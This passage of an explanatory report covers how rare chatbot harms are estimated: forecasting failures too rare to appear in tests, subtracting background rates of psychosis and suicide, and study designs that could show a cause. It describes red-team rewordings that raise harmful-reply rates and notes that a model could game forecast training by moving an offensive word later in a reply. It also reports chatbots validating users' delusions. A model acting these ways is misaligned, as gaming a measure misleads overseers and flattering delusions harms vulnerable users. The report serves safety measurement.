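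Some researchers start from the patients instead. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports on a study of cases at one large medical centre, where 61% of the patients were having their first episode of psychosis. Clinicians can confirm the illness, which isn't possible from a log, but they don't know how many people in the area had similar conversations and stayed well. Lawsuits can also link a conversation to its outcome. OpenAI says a court has combined mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. These cases may show how harm happens, but the users whose families sue aren't a random sample.

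Linking conversation logs to later injuries would take a follow-up study with a fixed plan. The developer would choose random groups of flagged and unflagged users and record the date of each selected conversation. With the users' consent, an independent body would match them to hospital and death records and count the injuries in a set period afterwards. It could give the developer only totals, so the company would never see anyone's medical history. The study would give the injury rate in each group, but not the share of injuries that the chatbot caused.

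The privacy protections that make log sampling acceptable also make this matching difficult. Williams and colleagues removed account details before analysing any conversation. Many users also have no account, give a false name or talk to several chatbots. The developer would have to ask users for permission before removing the details, and people in crisis might be the least likely to agree.

The study would also have to be large. Measuring an injury rate of 1 in 500 to within 20% would require about 96 injuries, so the flagged group would need about 48,000 users. If the rate among unflagged users were 1 in 20,000, that group would need about 1.9 million. A volunteer panel of 100,000 would be too small for either group. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15% a week, the panel would include about 150 people with explicit signs of suicidal intent in any one week, and at most 7,800 over a year.

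## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

If a developer tests a model on 100,000 queries and finds no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1 in 33,000. The test can't distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion, because it would probably find no failures in either case. But at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day and a one-in-a-billion failure two or three times. Ruling out rates above one in a billion by direct testing would take 3 billion queries without a failure.

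Researchers have two main ways to forecast failures too rare to appear in tests. They can extrapolate from near misses to untested queries, or make rare replies more common during sampling and then correct the estimate for that change.

### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, builds on the fact that a language model picks its words partly at random. The same query can get a safe reply thousands of times and then a dangerous one. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A query with p = 1 in 1,000 and one with p = 1 in a trillion will both usually pass a single test, although the first is a billion times more likely to fail it.

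The researchers estimate p for every query in a small test and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate than a probability. They then rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 can be expected to reach the highest score, and about one in 100 the tenth highest. They fit a straight line to these ten scores and extend it to rarer queries. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, the line is

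ψ(n) = α + β ln n,

where α and β come from the fit. Converting back to probabilities gives a power law:

−ln p(n) = C · n^(−β), with C = e^(−α).

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶). The exponent goes from −8 to −6, so its magnitude shrinks by a quarter for each tenfold increase in n (β ≈ 0.125).

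| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | Forecast |
| 1 billion | 1 in 12 | Forecast |

Adding up these probabilities over a billion queries, with one reply to each, gives about 30 failures. Only about 7 of them come from the thousand riskiest queries. The rest come from queries that would each fail less than once in 340 attempts, so a developer who blocked the thousand riskiest would still see most of the failures.

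The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. One type, the Gumbel, has an upper tail that falls exponentially, so the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with how language models improve during training. The analogy is only suggestive, so the case for the method depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

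### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries as tests and 10,000 to 90,000 other queries as mock deployments. From each test, they forecast the highest elicitation probability in the mock deployment. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the real value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the test had 900 queries and the mock deployment had 90,000.

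The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high. The method's forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

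Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when every query gets one reply, which is closer to a harm rate. When they forecast from 1,000 queries, their average error was a factor of about 20 for deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries. Such forecasts can suggest which problems deserve attention before a release, but they are too imprecise to support a claim that a model is safe. They also had no confidence intervals.

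None of these deployments was more than about a thousand times larger than its test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. That is twice as far on a logarithmic scale as anything the researchers checked, although they argue that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on that scale.

Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model. A dangerous reply can have many different wordings, and estimating their combined probability normally means sampling replies and grading each one. If p is 1 in a million, that takes millions of replies to a single query.

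### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost. The analyst samples from an altered model that produces harmful replies more often, then gives each reply a weight:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

The estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the harmful replies, divided by the total number of replies.

Suppose a model can give two harmful replies to a query, A and B, with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples from this model, the expected number of harmful replies is 0.05. An altered version of the model gives a harmful reply half the time.

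| Reply | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight | Expected number in 500 samples | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply A | 0.00009 | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 150 | 0.045 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.00005 | 100 | 0.005 |

The weights add up to 0.05, and 0.05 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, the correct probability.

The method works badly when the altered model gives a harmful reply much less often than the original model does. Suppose the original model also gives a harmful reply C with a probability of 0.0001, but the altered model gives it only once in 100,000 times. The true total is then 0.0002. More than 99% of the time, C won't appear in the 500 samples, and the estimate will be about half the true value. When C does appear, its weight of 10 makes the estimate about 100 times too high. The estimate is right on average over many studies, but a single study will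 almost certainly give a wrong answer that looks precise.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to five safety-trained open-weight models. They first sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled randomly 10,000 times per request. The importance-sampling estimates generally agreed with direct sampling while using as little as 5% of the samples, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

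The agreement is good evidence that the method works for probabilities high enough to measure with 10,000 replies. Direct sampling can't confirm the far lower estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

### RARETRAP

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that needs only a model's replies. It uses subset simulation, which splits one rare event into a series of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities.

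One of their experiments estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 20,000 tokens in response to a random prompt. The researchers began with 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest replies, all of at least 878 tokens. They varied these prompts, keeping only variations that still passed 878 tokens, until they had a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth of the new replies had at least 1,719 tokens, and in the next round the cut-off was 8,118. In the final set, about 33.5% of replies reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore

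0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.000335,

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries, which would have produced only about one such reply by direct sampling.

The study covered ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, and its estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where the researchers compared them. But it measured only overlong and repetitive replies, which waste computing power and rarely hurt anyone. The researchers also generated the prompts from random numbers, producing strings of tokens unlike anything most people would type. Changing the source of the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say their figures can be used to compare models under the same conditions but are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

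### Queries missing from the test

A forecast can also fail because real users send kinds of queries that the test doesn't include. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request when it gets a particular kind of prompt, which makes up one in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of 10 billion would contain about 100. If the model's scores on ordinary prompts are only weakly related to its scores on the rare kind, no method of extrapolating from the test can reliably predict these failures.

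Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on real messages from WildChat that its compilers had marked as toxic. The risk being forecast was the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast of the worst case was too low. In one sample, a forecast from 250 messages to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. Schwarzer and Niekum picked this sample to illustrate a large error, but an error that large is still worrying when extrapolating to only eight times as many messages.

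Jones and colleagues had mostly made the opposite error. A likely reason is that one model wrote all their queries from similar instructions, so the test and the mock deployment contained the same kinds of query. Real messages are more varied, and small differences in wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the riskiest rewording raised the chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19%.

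A random sample of recent conversations, like the one Williams and colleagues used to simulate deployments, would therefore be a better test than invented queries. It still wouldn't include attacks people devise after release, and Jones and colleagues did not test their method on such changes.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its highest scores lie closer to a straight line. On the toxic messages, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 3. The model could learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by moving an offensive word later in the reply. They recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

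### A power law that stopped

Extrapolation also assumes that the tail keeps its shape, but the cosmic-ray spectrum steepens. In *Observation of the suppression of the flux of cosmic rays above 4x10^19eV*, Abraham, Abreu and colleagues (2008) fitted a power law to particles that the Pierre Auger Observatory had recorded between 4 and 40 EeV, and it described them well. They then calculated how many particles the observatory should have recorded at higher energies if the same law had continued.

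| Particles above | Expected from the power law | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 40 EeV | 167 | 69 |
| 100 EeV | 35 | 1 |

The prediction was 2.4 times too high just beyond the fitted range and 35 times too high above 100 EeV. A forecaster could not have foreseen these errors from the quality of the fit between 4 and 40 EeV.

In 1966, Greisen, and separately Zatsepin and Kuzmin, had already predicted that the cosmic-ray spectrum would steepen near 50 EeV, because particles from distant sources lose energy to the cosmic microwave background. Nobody has a comparable theory of where the tail of a language model's distribution should bend, or in which direction. The cosmic-ray forecast was too high and the toxic-message forecasts were too low, so developers can't assume that extrapolation will overestimate the risk.

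Even if the line doesn't bend, a small error in its slope matters when the line is extrapolated far. In the earlier example, the exponent shrank to 75% of its previous value with each tenfold increase in n. With the same result at one query in 1,000, the expected number of failures in a billion queries would be about 13 instead of 30 if the correct figure were 80%, and about 74 if it were 70%. A line fitted to only ten scores could easily be wrong by this much.

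### Grader errors in the tail

Both methods also depend on a grader, and its false alarms can outnumber real harms, as they can in conversation logs. If the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000, nearly every safe query will appear to have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 10,000, and the fitted line will reflect the grader's mistakes.

Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem. In the example with replies A and B, about 250 of the altered model's 500 replies are harmless. The original model gives harmless replies almost all the time and the altered model half the time, so each harmless reply has a weight of about 2. Wrongly flagging one adds 2 ÷ 500 = 0.004 to the estimate, which is 40 times the true probability. People should therefore read the flagged replies with the largest weights before anyone relies on the result.

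### Checking a forecast after release

A developer can check a forecast by fixing the forecast, the grader and the definition of a failure before release, then comparing the forecast with the number of failures detected afterwards. Suppose the forecast is 30 failures per billion queries and the developer expects to detect half of them. The expected number of detected failures in the first billion queries is then 15. If failures are independent, the Poisson distribution gives about a 2% chance of a count below 7 or above 24. A count outside that range would be a good reason to doubt the forecast, the detection probability or the assumption of independence.

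If the failures are serious, it is better to check the forecast before the model has handled a billion queries. Elicitation probabilities make this possible because they are informative even when no failure has occurred. Soon after release, the developer could estimate them for 100,000 randomly chosen real queries. In the example, the line predicts that the highest will be about 1 in 2,400. If the line is right, there is a 90% chance that the highest will fall between about 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 200. A highest value of 1 in 3 would suggest that the tail is much heavier than the test implied, and the developer could restrict the model before many people encountered the problem.

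Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability throughout a deployment. The developer could also refit the line as use grows, so that no forecast covers more than a thousand times as many queries as have already been measured. The monitoring should use real conversations from the finished product, because a simulated environment can differ from the real one, as it did in OpenAI's deployment simulation.

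## Separating harm caused by chatbots from harm that would have happened anyway

Every week, thousands of ChatGPT's users would become psychotic or die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. Nearly all of them would have used a chatbot shortly beforehand, because they use one every week. These cases are the background, b. Without an estimate of b, nobody can tell whether a given number of harmed users is alarming or what coincidence would produce.

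### How many cases to expect by coincidence

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually involving delusions or hallucinations. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of adults under 65 and found 26.6 first-time cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people per year (95% interval 22.0 to 31.7). The World Health Organization's latest global suicide rate, for 2021, is 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025).

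Over a year, a group the size of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would have

1.2 billion × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 319,000 new cases of psychosis

and

1.2 billion × 8.9 / 100,000 ≈ 107,000 suicides,

or about 6,100 and 2,050 a week. Some of the people who die will also have talked to ChatGPT about suicide, as roughly 1.8 million users do each week at the rate OpenAI published. Such a conversation before a death is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the chatbot contributed to it.

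The real numbers depend on who the users are. The table shows how much they could change if all 1.2 billion users belonged to one age group or region. The regional suicide rates come from Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025), and the age-specific psychosis rates come from a study of six countries that Jongsma and colleagues cite.

| If all users were | Rate per 100,000 a year | Expected cases a year |
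|---|---|---|
| Typical adults (psychosis) | 26.6 | 319,000 |
| Aged 18 to 24 (psychosis) | 44.2 | 530,000 |
| Aged 60 to 64 (psychosis) | 5.5 | 66,000 |
| Typical of the world (suicide) | 8.9 | 107,000 |
| In Africa (suicide) | 11.5 | 138,000 |
| In the Eastern Mediterranean (suicide) | 4.0 | 48,000 |

A young user base therefore raises the expected number of psychoses considerably. The world suicide rate is also somewhat too low for this estimate because it includes children, who are about a quarter of the world's population but account for very few suicides. Excluding them would raise the expected number of deaths by about a third, to roughly 140,000.

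Background rates also depend on how cases are detected. Jongsma and colleagues found a pooled rate of 17.4 per 100,000 for schizophrenia and similar disorders in studies that counted people contacting a health service, but 90.9 in studies that used population registers. An analyst who counted cases among chatbot users from a national register, but took the background rate from studies of health services, could find a rate about five times the background even if chatbots caused none of the cases.

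These psychosis rates cover only first episodes. Many people who already have a psychotic illness also get worse each year, so the background for "worsened delusions" is larger than 319,000 and harder to estimate.

### Subtracting the background

In the estimate λ = (n − b) / (E · ε), b includes only recorded cases. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in one country, where 890 of them would die by suicide in a year anyway, and the chatbot causes 40 more deaths. Coroners record 80% of suicides as suicides, so n is 744 and b is 712. The estimate is

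(744 − 712) / (10 million × 0.8) = 4 deaths per million users,

which is correct. If the analyst subtracted 890 instead of 712, the chatbot would appear to have prevented deaths.

With small counts, chance can also push the observed count n below the expected background b. Suppose a clinic expects three new psychosis patients a year who happen to be heavy chatbot users. If it sees none, the estimated number of cases due to chatbots is −3. The ordinary 90% upper limit is also negative, at 2.3 − 3 = −0.7.

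Feldman and Cousins, in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, solved this problem for physicists searching for rare neutrino events. Let s be the expected number of recorded cases that the chatbot caused, so that μ = s + b. For each possible s, they rank the counts by the ratio

R = P(n, if the signal is s) / P(n, if the signal is s*),

where s* is the value that fits n best without being negative. It equals n − b, or zero if n − b is negative. They accept counts in order of R, highest first, until the accepted counts have a total probability of at least 90%. The interval for an observed count contains every s for which they accepted that count.

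For example, if b is 3 and s is 0.5, the probability of seeing no cases is 3%. But even the best allowed value, s = 0, gives only 5%. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.6, which is high enough for zero to be accepted, along with every count up to 6. Repeating this for all values of s gives the following intervals when b is 3.

| Recorded cases | n − b | Feldman–Cousins 90% interval for s |
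|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 to 1.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 to 4.42 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.15 to 8.47 |
| 10 | 7 | 2.63 to 13.50 |

The clinic would need at least six cases to rule out zero. The intervals change from upper limits to two-sided ranges as the count grows, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between the two. People tend to make that choice after seeing the result. In one of Feldman and Cousins's examples, a physicist quotes an upper limit for weak results and a two-sided interval for strong ones, and the resulting "90%" intervals contain the true value only 85% of the time. A company that did the same with its harm data would have the same problem.

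A clinic that expects three background cases and sees none gets an upper limit of 1.08, while a clinic that expects no background cases and sees none gets 2.44. This looks unfair, because the first clinic was just lucky. Feldman and Cousins recommend that anyone who records fewer events than the expected background also publish the average limit that such a study would get if there were no signal.

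Their method also assumes that b is known exactly. If the clinic sees six patients, the interval starts at 1.08 when b is 2 and at zero when b is 4, so a small error in the background can change whether chatbots appear to cause any cases. *Limits and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* presents a method for when the background and the detection probability are both uncertain. For each value of s, the analyst uses the background and detection probability that best fit the data. This works well in simulations, but the analyst still has to specify how uncertain the background is.

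### Why more users stop helping

If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, there would be about 1,070 extra deaths a year. The standard deviation of a Poisson count of 106,800 is 327, so the excess would be 3.3 standard deviations. An excess that large would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 years.

This calculation treats the background figure of 106,800 as exact, but nobody knows the background that precisely. *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* (Weaver, Bertolacci and colleagues, 2025) estimated 746,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, with a range of 692,000 to 800,000. The World Health Organization's estimate for the same year is 727,000. The two estimates differ by 2.6%, and the range around the first extends about 7% either way.

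If f is the standard error of the background as a fraction of it, the standard error of the excess is

√(b + (f · b)²).

The first term comes from chance variation. The second term grows as fast as the excess, so adding users doesn't reduce its size relative to the excess. A range of ±7% corresponds to an f of about 3.7%.

| Users followed for a year | Expected suicides | 1% excess | Typical chance variation | Typical error in the background |
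|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1,068 | 11 | 33 | 40 |
| 120 million | 10,680 | 107 | 103 | 395 |
| 1.2 billion | 106,800 | 1,068 | 327 | 3,950 |

With 1.2 billion users, the excess is 0.27 of a standard error, and having ten times as many users would hardly raise that ratio. For a 1% excess to reach two standard errors, the analyst would have to know the background to within about 0.4%.

That is a long way off. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* explains that countries with about 61% of the world's suicides lack good enough death records, so WHO has to model their rates. Classification is uncertain even where records exist. In the death records for 2015, Weaver and colleagues found about 304,000 deaths with suicide as the stated cause and added another 75,000, mostly from deaths of undetermined intent. That correction is about 25 times as large as the effect in question.

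The background rate of suicide also changes for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The European Union's rate fell from 10.6 per 100,000 in 2022 to 10.4 in 2023, according to Euronews' *World Suicide Prevention Day* (2026). A 2% fall in one year could hide a 1% rise due to chatbots. The fall is weak evidence about chatbots either way, since the rate had been falling for a decade and far fewer people used chatbots in 2023 than do now.

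If ChatGPT had a much larger effect, such as raising its users' suicide rate by 20%, the excess would be visible, at more than five standard errors. But that assumes an accurate count of suicides among ChatGPT's users and an appropriate background rate for them, neither of which death certificates provide.

### Attempts to count the cases

Since population totals can't reveal a small effect, several researchers have looked for individual cases. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, surveyed his readers in 2025 and published the results in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He didn't tell readers the survey's subject beforehand, and 4,156 took it. The main question was whether they or anyone close to them (family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends) had shown signs of AI psychosis.

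Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 such people, for a total of 623,400. Respondents reported 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000. He treated this as a yearly figure, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. To test the method, he also asked how many of these people had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, close to the true rates of 0.4% and 1.3%.

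Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to involve at least odd beliefs.

| Condition of the person | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had another major risk factor, such as drug use | 19 |
| Had no known risk factor and developed odd beliefs, but not clear psychosis | 16 |
| Had no known risk factor and became fully psychotic | 6 |

Counting only the last group gives Alexander's strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year. With only six cases, random variation alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 220,000 to 1 in 37,000.

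The check on twins and Michaels suggests that 150 acquaintances was a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show that people notice their friends' delusions as reliably as they know their friends' names. Alexander acknowledges this, as well as that his readers aren't typical, and offers only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

A bigger problem is that he didn't subtract the cases that would have happened anyway. At the pooled rate, about 166 of the 623,400 acquaintances would develop psychosis for the first time in a year with or without chatbots. If 4% of those 166 happened to be absorbed in a chatbot when they fell ill, and had no risk factor the respondent knew of, coincidence would account for all six strict cases. The strict estimate is also only about 4% of the normal incidence of psychosis, which is uncertain by almost 20%, so national statistics wouldn't show the increase even if chatbots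 had caused every strict case.

Researchers in Denmark searched the medical records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients (Aarhus University, *New research*; details in Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). The records covered September 2022 to June 2025 and held more than 10 million clinical notes. A search for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers independently read each of these notes and settled their disagreements by discussion.

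They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Eleven had worse delusions, six had worse suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to injure themselves, and five had worse eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives about 1 in 1,400, but this isn't a harm rate. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so they probably recorded only a small share of the patients who used them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, therefore calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. He may be right about how many patients got worse while using a chatbot, but chatbots could still have harmed fewer than 38, because some of these patients might have got worse anyway. The researchers say they haven't shown a causal link.

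The study's entry in the OECD's public incident monitor omits that caution. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) says chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening mental health "and even suicides". An analyst who relied on such entries would count background cases as harm caused by chatbots.

For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. They kept 952 responses, 846 of them from people who had used generative AI. Of these users, 241 scored at elevated risk of psychosis on a standard questionnaire about early symptoms.

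| Share who | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Said AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| Said AI could reveal that they were special, unique or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% |

These figures don't count cases of psychosis, because a high score on the questionnaire isn't a diagnosis. The respondents were volunteers from a paid survey website, and a healthy sceptic might accept some of the other statements, such as that AI systems use people's data to influence world events. Everyone also answered only once. Buck and Maheux note that heavy use might worsen symptoms, symptoms might lead to heavy use, or something else might cause both.

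Their results are more useful for estimating the background among heavy users. Of the people who used AI several times a day, 47% were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of the others. Suppose people at elevated risk develop psychosis at ten times the rate of everyone else. Heavy users would then have about 1.6 times the incidence of other users even if AI had no effect. Researchers who found such a difference could easily mistake it for harm caused by AI.

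Collections of individual cases have no denominator, and sometimes the count of cases is doubtful too. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists 35 cases, but one is a 2005 experiment on relationships with computers and another is a 2018 study of a wellbeing app. Single case reports are more informative because they give the order of events. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old man whose chatbot use grew after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and begun treatment. The chatbot use they describe can't explain why he first fell ill, though it might help explain why he didn't get better. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

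Lawsuits can provide even more detail, because a court may obtain the complete conversations. But a court has to decide about one death, and a rate can't settle that. If heavy use multiplies the suicide rate in some group by R, then (R − 1) / R of the suicides among the group's heavy users are extra, meaning beyond the number expected without heavy use. That share is half if R is 2 and about 1 in 100 if R is 1.01, but the statistics don't show which deaths are the extra ones.

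### A new harm, or existing illness with a new outlet?

Østergaard is the best-known advocate of the view that chatbots make some people ill or more ill. He proposed in 2023 that they could feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, and his main argument is that chatbots tend to validate whatever a user believes. Friends and relatives usually challenge a strange belief or change the subject, whereas a chatbot may agree with it, elaborate on it and do so again the next night. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that many clinicians now see a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

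Experiments support the first step of this argument. In one, described in PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, researchers wrote 79 prompts that imitated symptoms of psychosis and paired each with an ordinary prompt of similar length and style. They submitted all the prompts to three chatbot versions. Because the paired prompts differed mainly in their psychotic content, the researchers could attribute differences in the replies to that content. They didn't test how such replies affect patients.

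Sceptics can point out that most of the people in these studies were already unwell or at risk. In Alexander's survey, 38 of the 60 people had a psychotic illness or a major risk factor, and every patient in the Danish study was in psychiatric care. Psychosis also most often begins in early adulthood, when many people use chatbots heavily. Someone who would once have believed that a television presenter was sending them messages may now believe it of ChatGPT, in which case the chatbot would have changed the content of the delusion without causing the illness.

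This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots caused most of these people's illnesses, but not to dismiss the harm. A person with bipolar disorder who would have stayed well without the chatbot has still been seriously harmed by it, which would also meet the European Commission's test of causation. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerability and a chatbot's tendency to flatter or invent things act together. If so, the two views are compatible, and the rate of harm could be high in a small group and close to zero in everyone else.

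Alexander's comparison with *folie à deux* suggests a way to test whether chatbots sustain delusions. In this rare condition, an isolated person adopts the delusions of someone they live with, and separating the two is usually enough for a cure. If chatbots sustain some delusions in the same way, patients who stop using them should recover faster than similar patients who don't. If chatbots are only an outlet for delusions, stopping should make little difference. The test needs a comparison group because many patients improve with treatment anyway.

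For now, it seems likely that chatbots sometimes make delusions worse, because the mechanism is plausible and clinicians in several countries describe similar cases. But nobody knows how often this happens, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

### Study designs that could identify a cause

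None of the counts above includes a comparison that shows what would have happened without the chatbot. One way to get it is a cohort study, in which researchers match each heavy user with a non-user of the same age, sex, country and psychiatric history, then follow both. If the two groups have rates λ₁ and λ₂, each needs an exposure of about

E = 7.85 × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence.

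| Difference to detect | Person-years in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% more new psychosis | 1.6 million |
| 20% more suicide | 4.9 million |
| 1% more suicide | 1.8 billion |
| Relapse in 25% of patients a year instead of 20% | 1,400 |

The last row is hypothetical, but it shows why existing patients, who also seem to be most at risk, are the most practical group to study. Non-users may be hard to find, since 89% of Buck and Maheux's respondents had used generative AI, and those who avoid it probably differ in other ways. Comparing heavy with light users is easier, but the matching must account for the higher background rate among heavy users. As a check, researchers could include an outcome that chatbots shouldn't affect, such as appendicitis. If that were also more common among heavy users after matching, the matching would have failed.

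Another approach compares each person with themselves at a different time, which removes the influence of genes, childhood and anything else that stays constant. Suppose researchers study 200 people admitted to hospital with a first psychosis. Sixty used a chatbot heavily in the month before admission but not in the same month a year earlier, and 30 did the reverse. The other 110 behaved the same way in both months, so they don't affect the estimate. The ratio of 60 to 30 suggests that heavy use doubles the risk.

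But chatbot use has been growing for everyone. If the same comparison among healthy people gave a ratio of 1.5, the increase in risk would be only about a third. Early psychosis can also keep people awake and isolate them, which may lead them to use a chatbot more. To rule this out, researchers would have to look at use before the first symptoms, and patients often can't say when those began.

Staggered releases avoid most of these problems. A company can give a new safeguard, such as a model that no longer agrees with delusions, to a random half of users a few weeks before the rest. Both halves then have the same expected background, so researchers can cancel it by subtracting one count from the other, without knowing its size. The remaining error is chance variation, which can be reduced by including more users.

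The choice of group still matters. If the safeguard prevented 1% of suicides, a trial with all 1.2 billion users would need about three years. Suppose the company instead studies the 1.8 million users who show explicit signs of suicidal intent in the week before the release, and that without the safeguard 1 in 500 of them would be admitted to hospital for self-harm in the following month. Each half would then have about 1,800 admissions without the safeguard. If the safeguard prevented 10% of them, the difference between the halves would be 180, about three times its standard deviation of 58, so one month would be enough.

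Someone would have to link accounts to hospital records, and a company shouldn't delay a safeguard it already knows works. But if a release has to take several weeks for technical reasons, the company could randomize the order in which accounts receive the safeguard without adding any delay. This would measure only the harm the safeguard prevents, which is part of the harm the chatbot causes, but it would be much better evidence of cause than another collection of cases.

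### Harm that chatbots may prevent

Comparisons like these measure a net effect. If a chatbot causes 1,000 suicides and prevents 1,500, its users will have 500 fewer than they would have had without it. The Feldman–Cousins method is unsuitable because it assumes the signal can't be negative. It would give an upper limit near zero and hide the benefit, so the analyst should use an ordinary confidence interval for the difference, which can include negative values.

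Case counts miss almost all prevented harm. If someone decides against suicide after a conversation with ChatGPT, no death is recorded, and their family has no reason to call a journalist or a lawyer. The 32 Danish patients with constructive uses are a rare exception. But they should not be weighed against the 38 apparent harms, because staff may be more likely to record problems than benefits, and easing loneliness is not equivalent to preventing a psychosis.

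The better evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed for therapy. Buck and Maheux cite early trials in which people who used AI for mental health support improved more than people on a waiting list. Østergaard finds the trials so far unconvincing and wants the same standard of evidence as for other treatments. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, and a specialised product tested under supervision may be much safer than a general chatbot used without it. But many people who confide in a general chatbot have no therapist, so their realistic alternative may be no help at all.

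A government deciding whether to restrict chatbots needs to know their net effect, but an engineer needs to know the harm and the benefit separately. A net effect of zero could mean that a chatbot does nothing, or that it causes a thousand deaths a year and prevents a thousand others. Random releases can also help separate harm from benefit if researchers report the results for different groups. For instance, a safeguard that ends every conversation about suicide might protect users whom the chatbot would have encouraged, but cut off others whom it was keeping alive.

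## Robotaxis: a harm rate measured from start to finish

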